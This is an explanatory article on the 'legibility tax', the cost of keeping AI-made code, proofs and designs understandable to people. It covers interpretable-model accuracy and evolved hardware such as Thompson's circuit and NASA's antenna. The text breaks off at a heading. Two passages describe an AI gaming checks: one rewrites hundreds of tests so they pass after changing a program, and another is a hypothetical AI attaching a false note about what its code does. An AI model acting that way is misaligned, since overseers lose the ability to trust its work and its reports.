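# The legibility tax: what it costs to keep AI-made engineering and research understandable to people

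## What is the legibility tax?

The legibility tax is the performance, money or time that people give up to keep a piece of work understandable to them. The term comes from research on language models, but it applies to anything an AI system makes that people rely on, such as programs, circuit designs or mathematical proofs.

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts its customers' orders overnight, and the system offers two. Both pass the company's tests. One is very fast, but no engineer at the company can work out how it works. The other is slightly slower, but an engineer can read it in an afternoon, check that it is correct, and change it when the company's needs change. If the company picks the readable program, it gives up some speed, pays for the engineer's afternoon and starts a little later, but it will probably have an easier time fixing the program when something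 breaks. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in which a highly capable AI writes a sorting routine that sacrifices readability for speed and brevity.

### Legibility and its neighbours

Work is legible when a competent person can follow it well enough to judge whether it is right and to change it. Legibility depends on who the reader is and how much time they have. An engineer may not be able to follow a proof that is legible to a number theorist, and a program that a specialist could understand in a month is not legible to a team that has only an afternoon.

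Researchers define legibility differently. For Kirchner and colleagues, an output is legible to people if they accept it as correct and similar-looking wrong outputs cannot fool them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict test, which grades a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works towards an answer, from 0 to 4 according to whether a person can read and follow it. Confused reasoning that tries wrong approaches can still earn a 4. The stricter test is closer to what the engineer needs, since following a program does her little good if she misses its error. Neither test measures whether people can change the work, which hardly matters for the answer to a maths problem but matters a great deal for code that a company will run for ten years.

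Correctness is separate from legibility. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the stated definitions and axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that the formal statement may still not mean what people take it to mean, and people have to check that themselves.

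In this case they did so within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct, and said they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. That work had barely begun, and mathematicians could not yet read the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a human-readable guide to the argument, but by 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

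Legibility also differs from explanation. An explanation is an account of how a system works or how it reached its output, and the account may be false. The AI in the opening example could attach a readable note saying that its fast program never alters the original orders, even if the program does alter them. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether a chain of thought reflects the model's real internal process, because nobody can yet fully interpret that process as reasoning. The product can be legible even when that process is not, since an engineer can check a readable program line by line without knowing how the AI arrived at it. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter makes the same distinction for science, setting aside the effort to see inside neural networks and asking whether people will understand their output.

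Formal verification is harder to distinguish from legibility because the two partly serve the same purpose. It is a computer-checked proof that a program or theorem meets a precisely written statement. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make such proofs cheap enough that programmers will stop reading AI-written code, much as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. They would still have to read the specification, which states what the code should do, and judge whether it describes the right behavior. Verification therefore reduces how much people must understand but doesn't eliminate the need to understand. It helps less with the other half of the definition, because an engineer who wants to change a verified program she can't follow must ask the AI for a new program and a new proof.

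Verification has also taken a lot of work. Kleppmann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify.

### Where the term comes from

The term "legibility tax" comes from "alignment tax", which the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines as the extra cost of building an aligned AI rather than an unaligned one. An aligned system does roughly what its developers and users intend. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and Paul Christiano with popularizing it.

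*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) offers the division of costs that best suits legibility. A *performance tax* is a drop in what the system can do compared with an unaligned version. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computing needed to win back the lost performance. If a model must always answer twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time or pay for human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing its predecessor, GPT-3. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that alignment adds before release. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and by the time of the post the company could align a new model in three.

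These parts of the tax can vary independently. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar split into performance, cost and date, and rates one approach to alignment very strong on performance but weak on date. A readable program may likewise run as fast as an unreadable one but reach customers a month late because the only engineer who could review it was busy.

Kirchner and colleagues credit "legibility tax" to Leike, although the phrase does not occur in Leike's post. They appear to have applied Leike's performance tax to readability. The model they trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one they trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) credits the term to Kirchner and colleagues and also uses it to mean a loss of accuracy. That meaning is too narrow for engineering, where much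 of the tax may be reviewers' hours and late releases. A company choosing between two programs needs the wider sense, which counts all three of Leike's taxes.

### The accounting

Call the value of a design V, measured by whatever the design is for: speed, accuracy, revenue. Now compare the best design of any kind with the best design that is also legible. Every legible design already belongs to the full set, so restricting the search to legible ones can never raise the best value attainable. The gross loss is

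V(best) − V(best legible),

and it is always zero or more. It is exactly zero when at least one of the best designs happens to be legible.

The inequality compares the best designs that exist, which a real search may not find. Real searches end early and involve mistakes, and a search limited to simple designs may go better because there are fewer of them and their faults are easier to see. The more legible of two actual products can therefore perform better without contradicting the inequality. This is also why Leike can speak of negative performance taxes. Human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, but neither of these OpenAI models was the best possible.

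To get from the gross loss to the net tax, add what it costs to review the legible design and what the company loses by waiting for the review. Then subtract what legibility saves later, mainly in debugging and maintenance:

net tax = gross loss + review + delay − savings.

Each item counts only the difference from what the illegible design would have involved. If the company would have spent two days testing the fast program anyway, those two days don't count toward the tax. V has to leave out later upkeep, or the sum would count the savings twice.

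Suppose an illegible program is worth 100 to a company and a legible one 97, so the gross loss is 3. Review costs 8, delay costs 5, and easier repair saves 10 over the life of the program. The net tax is 3 + 8 + 5 − 10 = 6, so the company does better with the illegible program. If easier repair saved 20 instead, the net tax would be −4, and the legible program would be cheaper overall despite being slower. Measuring only performance would give a tax of 3 in both cases.

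The savings are the hardest item to estimate because they come from avoiding problems. *Comprehension Debt*, an essay on AI-written software, describes one way these problems start. An AI changes how a program behaves, then rewrites hundreds of the program's tests to match. The tests all pass, but they no longer show whether the change was a good one, so the company needs someone who understands the program to judge it. That person's value to the company depends on how often such changes go wrong and how much damage they do, and the company will not know either figure when it chooses between the two programs. The costs of review and delay do appear in this month's budget, so a manager who trusts only visible costs will tend to overstate the tax.

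### Who pays

The calculation so far covers only one firm. The result for society can differ, because the harm from a badly understood system often falls on people who had no part in choosing it. Kleppmann makes this point about ordinary bugs, which economists call a negative externality because users bear much of the harm instead of the developer. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing bugs will count only the harm that comes back as lost business or repair work.

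The net tax in the invented example was 6. Suppose the readable program would also spare the company's customers outages that would have cost them 9, and that the company would never have compensated them. The private tax is still 6, but the social tax is 6 − 9 = −3. The company therefore has reason to choose the illegible program, even though the readable one would be better for everyone taken together. If customers also lose 4 by waiting for the readable program, the social tax rises to 1. Outside effects don't always favor legibility, so somebody has to estimate them case by case.

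Proofs have externalities too. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no accompanying paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. Rubinstein and others are doing that work instead, and if they succeed, any mathematician who can use the ideas will benefit. The person best placed to make a piece of work legible may bear little of the burden of leaving it illegible.

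### What is in dispute

People disagree about how large the tax is. Carter suspects that some loss of legibility may be necessary for real breakthroughs, because an AI scientist has no intrinsic reason to keep to human concepts. Yet Carter also holds that discoveries nobody can interpret cannot be put to use. Carter's own example of the diabetes drug metformin suggests that this is a matter of degree: doctors have prescribed it for decades without fully understanding how it works, though trials show that it is effective. Kirchner and colleagues, however, warn that their own measurement may overstate the tax, and Kim and Lee report removing nearly all of it by having a separate model rewrite finished solutions, though they did not test the rewritten solutions on human readers.

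The other disagreement is over whether competition will stop firms from paying the tax. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless everyone must meet the same standard. The same argument applies to legibility when the private tax is positive. When it is negative, a firm that calculates this correctly will keep its work readable without being required to. The difficult cases are those like the overnight program, where the company saves 6 by choosing code it cannot read but its customers lose 9.

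## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

In a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict when the goal is to predict. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to trace how it reaches each output. One example is a short decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions. Breiman gave such trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and he favored black-box models, whose workings are too complex for a person to trace. His random forest is a black box because it combines the answers of many trees.

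Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued the opposite. In a 2019 paper, she urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) responds to Breiman that very small models predict about as well as complicated ones on most noisy problems where the data come as tables. A problem is noisy when the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, so no model can be nearly perfect. For example, two people with identical credit records may take out the same loan, and one repays it while the other loses a job and defaults.

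Part of the disagreement is over the word "simple". Rudin thinks Breiman meant linear models and the trees produced by CART, a 1984 method that picks one question at a time without checking whether the whole tree is the best available. Rudin also counts as simple trees that a modern computer has optimized as a whole, and generalized additive models, which draw a separate curve for each variable and add up the results. An additive model can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then leveling off, where a linear model can only show a steady rise or fall, and it still fits on a sheet of paper.

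The claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is easier to defend when "interpretable" is defined broadly. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they accept that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, especially for extremely small models. The accuracy lost therefore depends on how small a model has to be for its readers to follow it. A scorecard that a doctor must memorize will lose more accuracy than three pages of curves that an analyst can study.

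### Why some of the best models may be simple

Rudin's case rests on Breiman's observation, in the same 2001 paper, that for many datasets a large number of quite different models fit about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime.

To make this exact, let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let loss(f) be the error of a model f on the training data. Choose a small margin ε. Then

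Rashomon set = all f in F with loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + ε

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of F.

If the best tree is wrong on 25% of cases and ε is 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 26%. If F contains a million trees and 2,000 of them qualify, the Rashomon ratio is 0.2%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove that under certain conditions a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. They start with a complicated class of models that contains a simple class, and measure the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ. They assume the loss is smooth, meaning two models a distance d apart differ in loss by at most K × d for some fixed K. They also assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some small distance δ.

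1. Take a good complicated model whose loss is comfortably below the limit. Because the loss is smooth, all the models within δ of it are good too. Together they form a ball inside the Rashomon set.
2. Fit as many of these balls into the set as possible without letting them overlap. A larger set has room for more.
3. Each ball has a simple model in it, because some simple model lies within δ of the ball's center.
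4. These simple models are nearly as accurate as the best complicated one, since the balls lie inside the Rashomon set. They are also all different, since the balls do not overlap.

A set with room for four balls therefore contains at least four accurate simple models. The closeness assumption is reasonable for some classes. For example, a function that takes only ten values can match any curve between 0 and 1 to within 0.05.

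That assumption, however, is enough to guarantee one accurate simple model, even if the Rashomon set is tiny. If every good complicated model has a simple neighbor within δ, then so does the best one, and its neighbor loses at most K × δ. A large set only adds more accurate simple models. The guarantee applies in practice only if simple models really do come that close, and Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

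They also consider a version in which the simple models are a random sample of the complicated class, with no assumption about closeness. If 1% of all models are good and 500 are simple, the chance that all 500 miss the Rashomon set is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. But when Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio of good models to all models on 38 public datasets, using trees of depth seven, even the "large" ratios were only about 1 in 10^39. A random sample would almost never include a model from so small a set. When simple models do well on such data, it must be because they approximate the good complicated ones, as the first version assumes.

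The experiments supported the link between large Rashomon sets and simple models. On every dataset with a large Rashomon ratio, five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, came within about 5 percentage points of one another in accuracy. The methods also sometimes performed alike even when the measured ratio was small. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first, because if they perform alike, an interpretable model is probably worth looking for. Five points is a wide band, though, since most of the accuracy gaps in debates about the legibility tax would fit inside it.

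### What noise has to do with it

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large number of equally good models to noisy outcomes, and describes how that noise leads to simple models.

The first step is that random noise in the outcomes raises the variance of a model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error rate rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. The variance of its error on a single case, p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from about 0.05 to 0.18.

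With more variance, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new data. The main term in Semenova and colleagues' bound grows with the square root of the variance divided by the number of training cases. A flexible model can then fit chance patterns in the data, and an analyst who tests it on held-out cases will notice and switch to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, this kind of testing led to shallower trees.

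The simpler class also has a larger Rashomon ratio, the share of its models that perform well, because each extra level of a tree creates many more bad trees than good ones. Semenova and colleagues found that the ratio fell as models became more complex on all 19 datasets they examined. With a larger share of good models to choose from, the analyst has a better chance of finding one that is simpler still. The researchers say the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

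This explains why added complexity improves accuracy so little when data are noisy and limited, but it does not mean that the world itself is simple. The number of training cases is in the denominator of that bound, so an analyst with a hundred times as much data can use a more complicated model, and choosing an interpretable one may again mean giving up accuracy.

Noise also limits what a test can detect. If a model is right 75% of the time and the test has 1,000 cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

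√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points. Models with true accuracies of 74%, 75% and 76% could easily finish in any order. At 99% accuracy the standard error would be only 0.3 points. Testing two models on the same cases helps somewhat. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1 point, so a real gap of 1 point will still often go unnoticed.

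A tie on such a test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap too small to detect can still cause many errors. At best, 1,000 test cases can show that the loss in accuracy is probably below two or three points. A lender that decides a million applications would make 5,000 more mistakes if it gave up just half a point.

### Manholes and loans

Rudin came to these views through work on New York City's power grid. From 2007 Rudin's team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. The data were extremely noisy, and complex methods such as boosting, which builds a model out of many small trees, were no more accurate than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. The power company's engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team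 find faults in the data and restate the problem. Rudin credits this process with making the predictions more accurate overall, a gain that a comparison of models on fixed data would not have shown.

Interpretable models showed no sign of giving up accuracy in a test on credit data. FICO, the largest American credit-scoring company, released the data in 2018 for a competition to explain black-box models. The task was to predict from 23 variables whether a borrower would default, and the organizers believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports average accuracy over ten test sets. The black boxes ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 72.7% for a support vector machine, with an eight-layer neural network at 72.2%. Logistic regression got 73.1%. An interpretable model that first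 scores related variables in groups and then combines the scores had the highest accuracy, 73.8%. A single tree with seven leaves, which a computer found in about eight seconds, reached roughly 72%. Results varied by about two points from one test set to the next, so the order of the models means little.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company, had made the same point in a 2001 comment on Breiman's paper. He wrote that a large scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception.

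American courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that can require more than 130 inputs, to help decide on bail, sentencing and parole. According to the survey by Rudin and colleagues, it does not seem to predict reoffending any better than a decision tree that uses only a couple of variables.

These cases are good evidence that interpretable models can handle high-stakes problems without losing accuracy. But we can't infer much from them about how often this happens, because Rudin or close collaborators picked nearly all of them.

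### Wider comparisons

The largest recent study covers many more datasets but leaves out black-box models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine interpretable methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven for predicting categories on 79. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and capped ordinary decision trees at a depth of six to keep them readable.

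For predicting numbers, the choice of interpretable method mattered a lot. The best were explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. That supports Rudin's suspicion that Breiman saw a large tax partly because the simple models of the time were too simple. For predicting categories, most of the methods were hard to tell apart by performance.

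Billa and colleagues use the phrase "interpretability tax" differently, to mean the extra time a computer needs to find a sparse model. Optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary ones. They were much smaller but slightly less accurate. Better optimization made trees easier to read but did not remove any accuracy gap between trees and black boxes.

Each final training run in the study was limited to at most five minutes on a single processor core, so the factor of 100 adds only a few minutes of cheap computing per model. People's time is likely to cost more. Rudin and colleagues warn in their survey that analysts may have to revise their definition of "interpretable" several times with experts in the field, and that a readable model usually exposes problems in the data which someone then has to fix.

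Two other studies do include black boxes, and try to make neural networks themselves easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) modified TabICL, a network trained on millions of artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. They replaced its last stage with a weighted average of past outcomes, so that a doctor, for example, could see which earlier patients most influenced a prediction of diabetes. On 55 datasets their system, KernelICL, was right 82.88% of the time, against 83.05% for a single copy of TabICL and 83.33% for a group of copies voting together. These differences were not statistically significant.

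Those figures understate how much accuracy is lost when a person must be able to check the predictions. At 82.88% accuracy, KernelICL typically spreads its weight over the equivalent of 29% of the training cases. With 10,000 past patients, the doctor would have to look through about 2,900 of them. When Miftachov and colleagues limited each prediction to five past cases, few enough for a person to check, accuracy fell to 81.28%, nearly two points below a single copy of TabICL. Even then, the doctor sees only which patients the system treated as similar, because a neural network determines similarity in a way nobody can trace.

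In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared plain models, black boxes and a neural network of their own design on seven datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and weights every category equally. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, is the strongest black box on most of the datasets.

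| Dataset | Rows | Decision tree | Logistic regression | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.601 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.358 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.476 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
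| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

On customer churn and credit, the better of the two plain models trails XGBoost by only 0.015. On Covertype, which involves identifying the type of forest on a patch of land, the gap is about 0.10. Rudin's theory would predict roughly this larger gap, since the high scores suggest little noise and the dataset has more than half a million rows.

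The Gesture dataset fits this pattern less well. The task is to label the phases of a hand gesture, and every model scores poorly, yet the tree scores 0.19 below XGBoost. The outcomes may depend on the inputs in a complicated way that no model has fully learned, so an analyst can't conclude from poor accuracy alone that a problem is noisy and a small tree will do. The comparison left out additive models and optimized trees, though, so the gap between interpretable models and black boxes may be smaller than these figures.

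XNNTab, Elhadri and colleagues' own network, recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy on Gesture and about a third of it on Covertype. It predicts by adding up internal features, and a separate program writes a short rule to describe each feature. They call the result fully interpretable. On Spambase, a prediction uses about three features on average, which is easy to follow. On Covertype it uses 115, so the gain in accuracy comes with much more reading for anyone who wants to trace a prediction. The rules are also incomplete. On Spambase, they cover only 31 to 56% of the cases that strongly activate the feature they describe.

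### Does the argument reach code, chips and proofs?

Rudin explicitly limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so labeling it involves little noise, and large neural networks dominate tasks of that kind. Rudin and colleagues add that when a complicated function determines every outcome without noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Simple models can also be good enough on problems with little noise if the categories are easy to tell apart. Almost any method can sort clean images of handwritten digits, for example, because the digits look so different from one another.

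Code, chip designs and proofs are mostly not noisy. A correct sorting program always returns the same list for the same orders, an addition circuit has one right answer for each pair of numbers, and a step in a proof either follows or doesn't. No company would accept a program that loses 1% of its orders just because that error rate is statistically close to the best. The smoothness assumption fails too, since changing a single character can make a correct program fail on every input. Speed does vary a little from run to run, but an engineer can repeat the test enough times to detect even a small difference in speed.

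So the evidence from prediction applies to engineering only where engineers have to forecast something uncertain, as with the manholes. Most engineering doesn't require this, and a low legibility tax there would need another explanation.

Many different programs can compute the same function. A programmer can reorder steps that don't depend on each other, or use another method, and get exactly the same outputs. The set of correct programs is therefore infinite even without noise in the data, and it may seem that some of them must be legible.

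Having many correct programs does not guarantee that any of them is easy to read. Adding useless instructions to one correct but unreadable program in a million different ways produces a million more correct programs, none of them easier to read. The theorem about Rashomon sets guarantees simple models by assuming that every good model has a simple one nearby, and there is no general reason to expect that of programs.

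Some functions have no short program. There are 2^1024 functions that take 10 bits of input and answer yes or no, since each of the 1,024 possible inputs can get either answer. Fewer than 2^1000 programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 16 million of these functions can have a program that short. For nearly all the rest, a programmer can hardly do better than list all 1,024 answers. With 30 bits of input, the list would have about a billion entries, too many for anyone to follow.

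A trained neural network may be hard to turn into readable code that does exactly the same thing, because its behavior is already fixed and may have no short description. Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy whenever someone approximates a model that has already been chosen, even on data where a new interpretable model would have been just as accurate.

The functions that people ask programmers for are usually much better behaved, because somebody has to be able to describe them. Sorting, for example, is easy to specify as returning the same items in order. That specification leads to a legible program, which tries every arrangement until it finds one that is in order. The program is correct and a beginner could understand it, but 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years.

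The same approach works for any task that has a finite number of possible answers, each of which a readable program can check. People never have to give up correctness to make these tasks legible. They may have to give up speed, and how much depends on whether anyone can find a method that is both fast and readable. Merge sort is such a method for sorting. It splits a list in two, sorts each half and then merges them, and it handles 20 items in fewer than 100 comparisons. The only way to learn whether other tasks have an equivalent is to compare actual designs, including the hardware that machines have found by search.

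## When have designs that people could not explain beaten human ones?

The most famous hardware of this kind came from a search that started with random settings for a reconfigurable chip. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) sought a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, or with parts that charge at a known rate, but Thompson provided neither. The search could use only 100 of the chip's cells, each of which responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

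A string of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells did and how they connected. The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. Generate 50 random strings.
2. Load each one onto the real chip, play it ten half-second tones in random order, and score it by how much its average output differs between the two tones.
3. Keep the best string unchanged, and breed 49 more from high-scoring parents, mostly by joining parts of two strings and then flipping a few bits at random.
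4. Repeat for 5,000 generations.

The experiment involved about 250,000 five-second tests over two to three weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to do it perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet holding the cell constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

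Thompson and a colleague later worked out part of the answer. Within 200 nanoseconds of a pulse ending, the circuit determines how long the pulse was, but every part they could observe was inactive during the pulse. They could not find out how the circuit timed it. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could do the task.

Thompson thought a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but conceded that a brilliant one might prove him wrong. The experiment had no human design for comparison, so it is better evidence that a search can find a working circuit nobody can explain than that such a circuit beats a human one.

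### Why an unrestricted search can win

Thompson argues that people have to restrict a design to think about it. Nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a chip at once, so engineers divide the system into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and treat each group of parts as a single unit in a larger design. Those limits make a circuit legible, but they rule out every circuit that works because of side effects between its parts. A search that scores only the behavior of the whole circuit doesn't need the limits.

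Suppose a filter on a radio chip scores 10. Reshaping either of two metal strips alone lowers the score to 8, but reshaping both raises it to 13 because each change makes up for a fault in the other. An engineer who judges the strips one at a time will leave both unchanged, but a search that sometimes changes several strips at once can find the better filter.

A single interaction like that is easy to explain once somebody notices it, so people can understand a design that relies on one by studying it, without giving up performance. But 100 parts have 4,950 pairs, as well as many larger groups, and a design's performance may come from thousands of small effects that nobody can describe much more briefly than by giving the full layout. In that case, people may have to accept worse performance to get a design they can follow.

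### Antennas, sorting routines and radio chips

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission provides a measured comparison between an evolved antenna and a human design. The mission's three small satellites, launched in March 2006, carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space, a radio antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved short programs for building the antenna in a simulator, with steps such as adding a length of wire or turning about an axis. They scored each candidate on how strongly it would radiate at the angles the mission needed and on how well it matched the radio's circuits. According to the NASA note *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the engineers used two evolutionary algorithms and built the best antenna from each.

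The mission's managers had also hired a contractor, who designed a conventional helical antenna. Each satellite needed two antennas, so the engineers tested pairs on a model of the spacecraft. A pair of conventional antennas was 38% efficient, a mixed pair 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

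This margin is large, but it is over one contractor's design in one style. The legibility tax depends on the best antenna that an engineer could have designed and explained, which may have been much better than 38%. NASA could trust the antenna without an explanation of every bend in the wire because engineers could measure its signal in a test chamber. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, one of the antenna's designers, says that some electrical engineers do not care what is inside a black box as long as it works, while others want to understand it. The first attitude is easier to defend for an antenna than for a program that must handle untested inputs.

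People also need to be able to change a design, and the search helped with that. While the first evolved antenna was in testing, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, which changed the requirements. Linden and colleagues ran the search again and had a new prototype within a month. They still had to understand the type of antenna they were using. The new orbit required a signal straight along the antenna's axis, which the original could not send because its four identical arms made it symmetrical. So they restricted the search to antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had proved hard to build precisely.

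In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev improved on sorting code that programmers had been refining for decades. It learned by trial and error to build short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and was rewarded for correctness and speed. Its routine for three items used 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. DeepMind reported that its routines sorted very short lists up to 70% faster and lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster. They became part of a widely used C++ library.

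The saved instruction is easy to explain. At one point the human routine found the smallest of A, B and C, even though an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so finding the smaller of A and B was enough. AlphaDev beat the human programmers here, but once somebody had noticed the shortcut, the routine could be kept legible without making it slower.

Radio-frequency chips are a stronger candidate for a lasting legibility tax. In work published at the end of 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of tiny metal squares would pass or reflect radio signals. The network is much faster than a physics simulation, so an optimizer can use it to try very many patterns. The resulting shapes look random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them but that they can work better. He also said that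 design work that used to take skilled engineers weeks now takes hours.

*Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (Schul, Mason and colleagues, 2026) describes microwave devices from similar searches that do things traditional microwave engineering could not. None of this measures the legibility tax, because the comparison is with standard practice and not with the best circuit an engineer could still explain. But a tax is plausible here, because nearby pieces of metal affect one another strongly at these frequencies and engineers usually keep those effects manageable by using a few familiar shapes.

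### Designs that people explained later

Some designs look incomprehensible until somebody studies them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked with them, including one from the physicist Mario Krenn. In 2014 Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the optical parts in the lab, looking for new forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn gave it two crystals that each emit a pair of photons. Each pair could be in three linked states, pictured here as both red, both green or both blue. Krenn therefore expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found an arrangement with 10.

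Krenn and an adviser needed a few days of discussion to see how the design worked. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's arrangement, one crystal produced all four photons, but nothing in the experiment could reveal which crystal it was, so the photons' source became one more property that could be entangled. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had never heard of and nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement.

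Once the physicists understood the trick, they could extend it to other experiments by hand. They also noticed that it connected quantum optics to graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Several groups have since tested predictions from that connection in the lab. When people can use an explanation to build new designs, that is good evidence that it is right. By that standard, nobody has explained Thompson's circuit, because the copy made from separate chips did not work.

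Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari later applied a similar approach to gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which a physics journal published in 2025. Detectors such as LIGO send laser light along arms several kilometers long and measure tiny changes in the arms' length. The search started from a large, flexible layout of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and adjusted their properties together to make a simulated detector more sensitive. Some of the resulting designs outperformed the leading human plan for a next-generation detector, even with realistic limits on the equipment.

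Adhikari, who had worked on LIGO for years, at first found the designs a mess that no person would have made. After months of work, the team learned that one of them used an extra three-kilometer ring to circulate light before it reached the final sensor. This reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had proposed decades earlier and nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that the idea would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start, but nobody has built the detector, so the gain has been shown only in simulation. The team published 50 of its designs, partly so that other physicists could try to understand them.

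For the designs that people did explain, the legibility tax was mainly the physicists' time. They needed days for the photon experiment and months for the detector. An organization that refused to use any design its staff could not immediately understand would have lost the whole improvement, when allowing time for study could have given it both the performance and the understanding. Searching for programs that people can read, as DeepMind's FunSearch does in mathematics, may shorten that study.

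### When conditions change

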